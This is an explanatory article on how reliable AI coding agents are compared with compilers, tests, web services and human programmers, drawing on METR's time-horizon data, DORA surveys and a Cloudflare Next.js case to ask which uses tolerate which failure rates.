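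The crossing point is extremely sensitive to small changes in the curves. For Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the model's curve was almost parallel to the human one. If people had succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point would have been 36 minutes. The post acknowledges this and calls for better human data.

A reader commenting on the post suggests that Opus 4.5's result may come partly from unexpected failures on easier tasks. Such failures flatten a model's curve, which can move the crossing point further out. A model that gets worse at short tasks could therefore appear to overtake people on longer ones.

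### Why METR's testers are a weak standard

METR paid its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than others, because it mainly wanted to know how long a successful attempt takes. The bonuses also gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task that paid better. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that the human horizon of an hour and a half is artificially low. Since METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, they say, one might expect a horizon of around eight hours.

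METR left failed human attempts out of its task times partly because many people failed for reasons that did not seem to apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. But Kwa and colleagues found that 16 of 32 sampled failed runs by OpenAI's older model o1 ended because the agent gave up too soon. METR also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

The contractors were also new to the code. When METR gave them real problems from one of its own projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. A maintainer fixed one problem in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. On a harder problem, the maintainer took 20 minutes, and the contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes before the project could use it. The models' results on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the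 maintainers' times would predict. An agent that matches the contractors may therefore still be a poor substitute for someone who knows the project.

Models have done worse than people on some of METR's tasks that require judgement, but newer models are doing better. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". OpenAI reported that its models still do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

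### A million builds and a thousand tasks

Suppose a team has compiled its software a million times without noticing a miscompilation. By the rule of three, the compiler's rate of noticed miscompilations is probably below 3 in a million. The team then gives agents 1,000 tasks, and they fail 50, a rate of 50,000 in a million. Per use, the agents probably fail at least about 17,000 times as often as the compiler noticeably does.

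The same 50 failures look ordinary when compared with those of human programmers. In DORA's survey, about 5% of released changes went wrong even in the best group of teams, after whatever review and testing the teams did.

Both figures in the example leave out errors that nobody noticed. The table shows how the totals change if people notice only some of the failures.

| Share of failures noticed | Miscompilations per million builds | Agent failures per 1,000 tasks | Unnoticed agent failures |
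|---|---|---|---|
| All | Under 3 | 50 | 0 |
| Half | Under 6 | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | Under 30 | 500 | 450 |
| 1% | Under 300 | Impossible | Impossible |

People noticed 50 failures in the agents' 1,000 tasks. The agents can't have failed more than 1,000 tasks, so people must have noticed at least 5% of the failures. The team's records give no such minimum for the compiler. A programmer whose program goes wrong will usually suspect the source code first, so a miscompilation could easily be recorded as an ordinary bug.

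The million builds also provide less evidence than a million independent tests would, because most builds repeat nearly the same code, and a compiler normally translates the same code in the same way. If the builds contained only 10,000 substantially different programs, the upper bound would rise from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If people also noticed only 1% of miscompilations, the bound would rise to 3%, close to the agents' 5%.

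The team's record therefore can't prove that compilers are thousands of times more reliable than agents. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers compiled real programs using compilers with known bugs. The bugs rarely affected the programs' test results.

### Five differences between the tools

Users need to know more about a tool than how often it fails, so the table also compares how serious the failures are, how easily people notice them, whether they happen again on a second attempt and how much work it takes to reverse them.

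| Tool | Frequency | Severity | Detectability | Repeatability | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Very low, but not measured in ordinary use | Usually harmless, occasionally serious | Low for miscompilations | High | Low once someone finds the cause |
| Automated tests | 1.5% of runs flaky at Google | Usually wasted time | High for false alarms | Low for flaky tests | Very low |
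| Web service with a four-nines target | Up to 1 in 10,000 requests | Depends on the service | High for error messages, low for wrong answers | Varies | Often just a retry |
| Programmer | 5% to 40% of a team's released changes | Trivial to disastrous | Depends on tests and review | Hard to measure | Usually low before release |
| Coding agent | Under 1% to over 90% of tasks | Trivial to disastrous | Often low, because the work looks finished | Mixed | Low for code, sometimes high for actions |

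The severity entries for programmers and agents are similar because their code can do the same damage. The tests behind most agent failure rates measure little of this damage, since few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake. A main contributor to the time horizon research, writing for METR (2026), also expects that when an agent needs help half as often, its failures will be more complex and each will take a person longer to sort out.

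A faulty program can look finished, as happened when the internet company Cloudflare used agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, and had other agents review the code. According to *Let's talk about LLMs*, the first public release could not run even the default Next.js application and had many security problems. The developers had chosen which features to include and then copied the matching tests, which left out some tests that the original project had added over the years for unusual and dangerous cases. One omitted test checked what happens when middleware, code that handles a request before it reaches the rest of the site, lacks a part it needs. Other middleware tests passed, so the middleware seemed to be covered.

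Researchers measure an agent's repeatability by giving it the same task several times, but they can't test a programmer this way because a person remembers the first attempt. Memory also helps programmers, who can explain the reasoning behind a mistake and may avoid repeating it. An agent normally starts a new run with only the information its harness supplies.

Even when each failed change is quick to reverse, frequent failures take up a lot of time. *Let's talk about LLMs* quotes a calculation by CircleCI for a team that makes five changes a day to its main code. If the success rate of the automated checks falls from 90% to 70%, failures rise from one to three every two days. At an hour each, the extra failures take up about 250 hours a year. In its 2025 survey, DORA looked for evidence that, as some people argue, AI helps teams fix problems so quickly that more frequent failures do little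 harm, and found none.

### Which uses tolerate which failures

Frequent failures are acceptable when people can see them at once and lose little by trying again. Tomassetti gives the example of a simple marketing website, which someone can check by opening it in a browser and clicking around. Prototypes and single-use scripts are similar. An agent that fails one time in five can still save time on such work.

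Less visible failures are tolerable if a check can find them easily. When an agent rewrites an existing program without changing what it does, engineers can run the old and new versions on thousands of inputs and compare the outputs, much as researchers do with compilers. A new caching system is harder to check because it may work correctly in every test and still be slow or use too much memory under a real workload.

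A success rate that sounds high may not be enough for work that has to be right and is hard to check. METR suggests that some of these tasks need success rates of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Even at 98%, an agent would fail 20 tasks in 1,000, and those failures would be hard to identify.

Login systems and cryptography can fail without visible errors, and the consequences can be serious. Trail of Bits recommends that models build such features from components that experts have already verified instead of writing new ones. This leaves fewer places for a dangerous mistake, though a model could still connect the components incorrectly.

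The acceptable failure rate is lowest for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, because neither a later test nor a second attempt can recover the data. The agent can work on a copy, or a person can approve the action first. Programmers often take the same precautions with each other's work.
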